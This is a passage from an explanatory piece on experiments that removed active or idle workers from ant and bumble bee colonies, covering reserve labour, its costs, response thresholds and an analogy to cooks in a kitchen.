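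| **Random fifth** | 6 | No significant change | No significant change |

Before they were removed, the most active ants spent 42% of their time on tasks, compared with an average of 18% for their colonies. If the other ants had carried on as before, removing these workers would have cut the average to about 12%. Instead, the average was back near its old level within a week. The busiest ants before the removal included many nurses and foragers. Two weeks later, the busiest were mainly ants that had previously stood still or wandered around the nest.

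When Charbonneau and colleagues removed the idle ants, the others did not become idle to replace them. They argue that random changes in activity would have replaced idle and active workers alike, so the colonies must have some way of replacing active workers in particular. A few idle ants became busy after every kind of removal, which suggests that the disturbance itself also had some effect.

The recovery was probably less complete than it sounds. The averages are per ant, so if a colony gained no new workers, the remaining four-fifths of the ants, working at the old rate, did a fifth less work in total. With only five colonies in the key condition, the experiment could also have missed a moderate drop in activity. The researchers measured how the ants spent their time but not how well they did their new jobs. The ants also had unlimited food close to the nest.

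Idle workers do not always step in when a colony loses active ones. *Randomness as a driver of inactivity in social groups* reports that researchers removed the most active bees from bumble bee colonies before the colonies needed extra defence or temperature control. The remaining active bees worked harder, while the idle bees stayed idle.

### What does the reserve cost?

Often more than half of a colony's workers are idle, and the colony still has to raise and feed them. *Lazy workers are necessary for long-term sustainability in insect societies* (Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues, 2016) links this inactivity to low short-term productivity. In the paper's simulation, however, colonies whose workers differed in how readily they responded to tasks lasted longer than colonies whose workers were all alike, because idle workers could take over from active ones.

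It is harder to say whether this protection justifies keeping workers idle. *Explaining workers’ inactivity in social colonies from first principles* (2023) reported no known study that had quantified the benefit of such a reserve. Idle ants may also store food for the colony, in which case counting them all as spare labour overstates what the colony gives up to keep them in reserve. A colony can use up its reserve. Charbonneau and colleagues suggest that it may replace lost idle workers only when it produces new ants, so a second loss soon after the first could do more damage.

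Human organisations generally keep smaller reserves of workers than social insect colonies do. Charbonneau and colleagues cite estimates that temporary, standby and other flexible workers make up 6.6% to 10.7% of the labour force in different countries, while 50% to 70% of social insects are inactive at any time. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a temporary worker may be busy all day. The researchers suggest that people may face more predictable conditions than insects, or may keep too few reserves.

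### Why ants are not like cooks with different habits

The ant experiment tests redundancy, as in the earlier calculation about spare team members. It provides little evidence about clashing conventions, because the replacements came from the same colony.

The ants may not need to know one another's habits. Charbonneau and colleagues did not identify how the colonies reassigned work, but one explanation that fits their results is that each ant has a *response threshold*, the level of need at which it starts a task. A nurse with a low threshold feeds the young when they are slightly hungry, so an ant with a higher threshold stays idle. If the nurse disappears, the young get hungrier until the idle ant's threshold is reached and that ant starts feeding them.

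A cook who responded to empty pots in this way could cover for Ana without knowing what she used to do. But thresholds would not help Ben work out what Cleo meant by leaving an onion on the counter. To study that kind of failure in ants, researchers would need newcomers that could do the work but had learned to respond to different signals.
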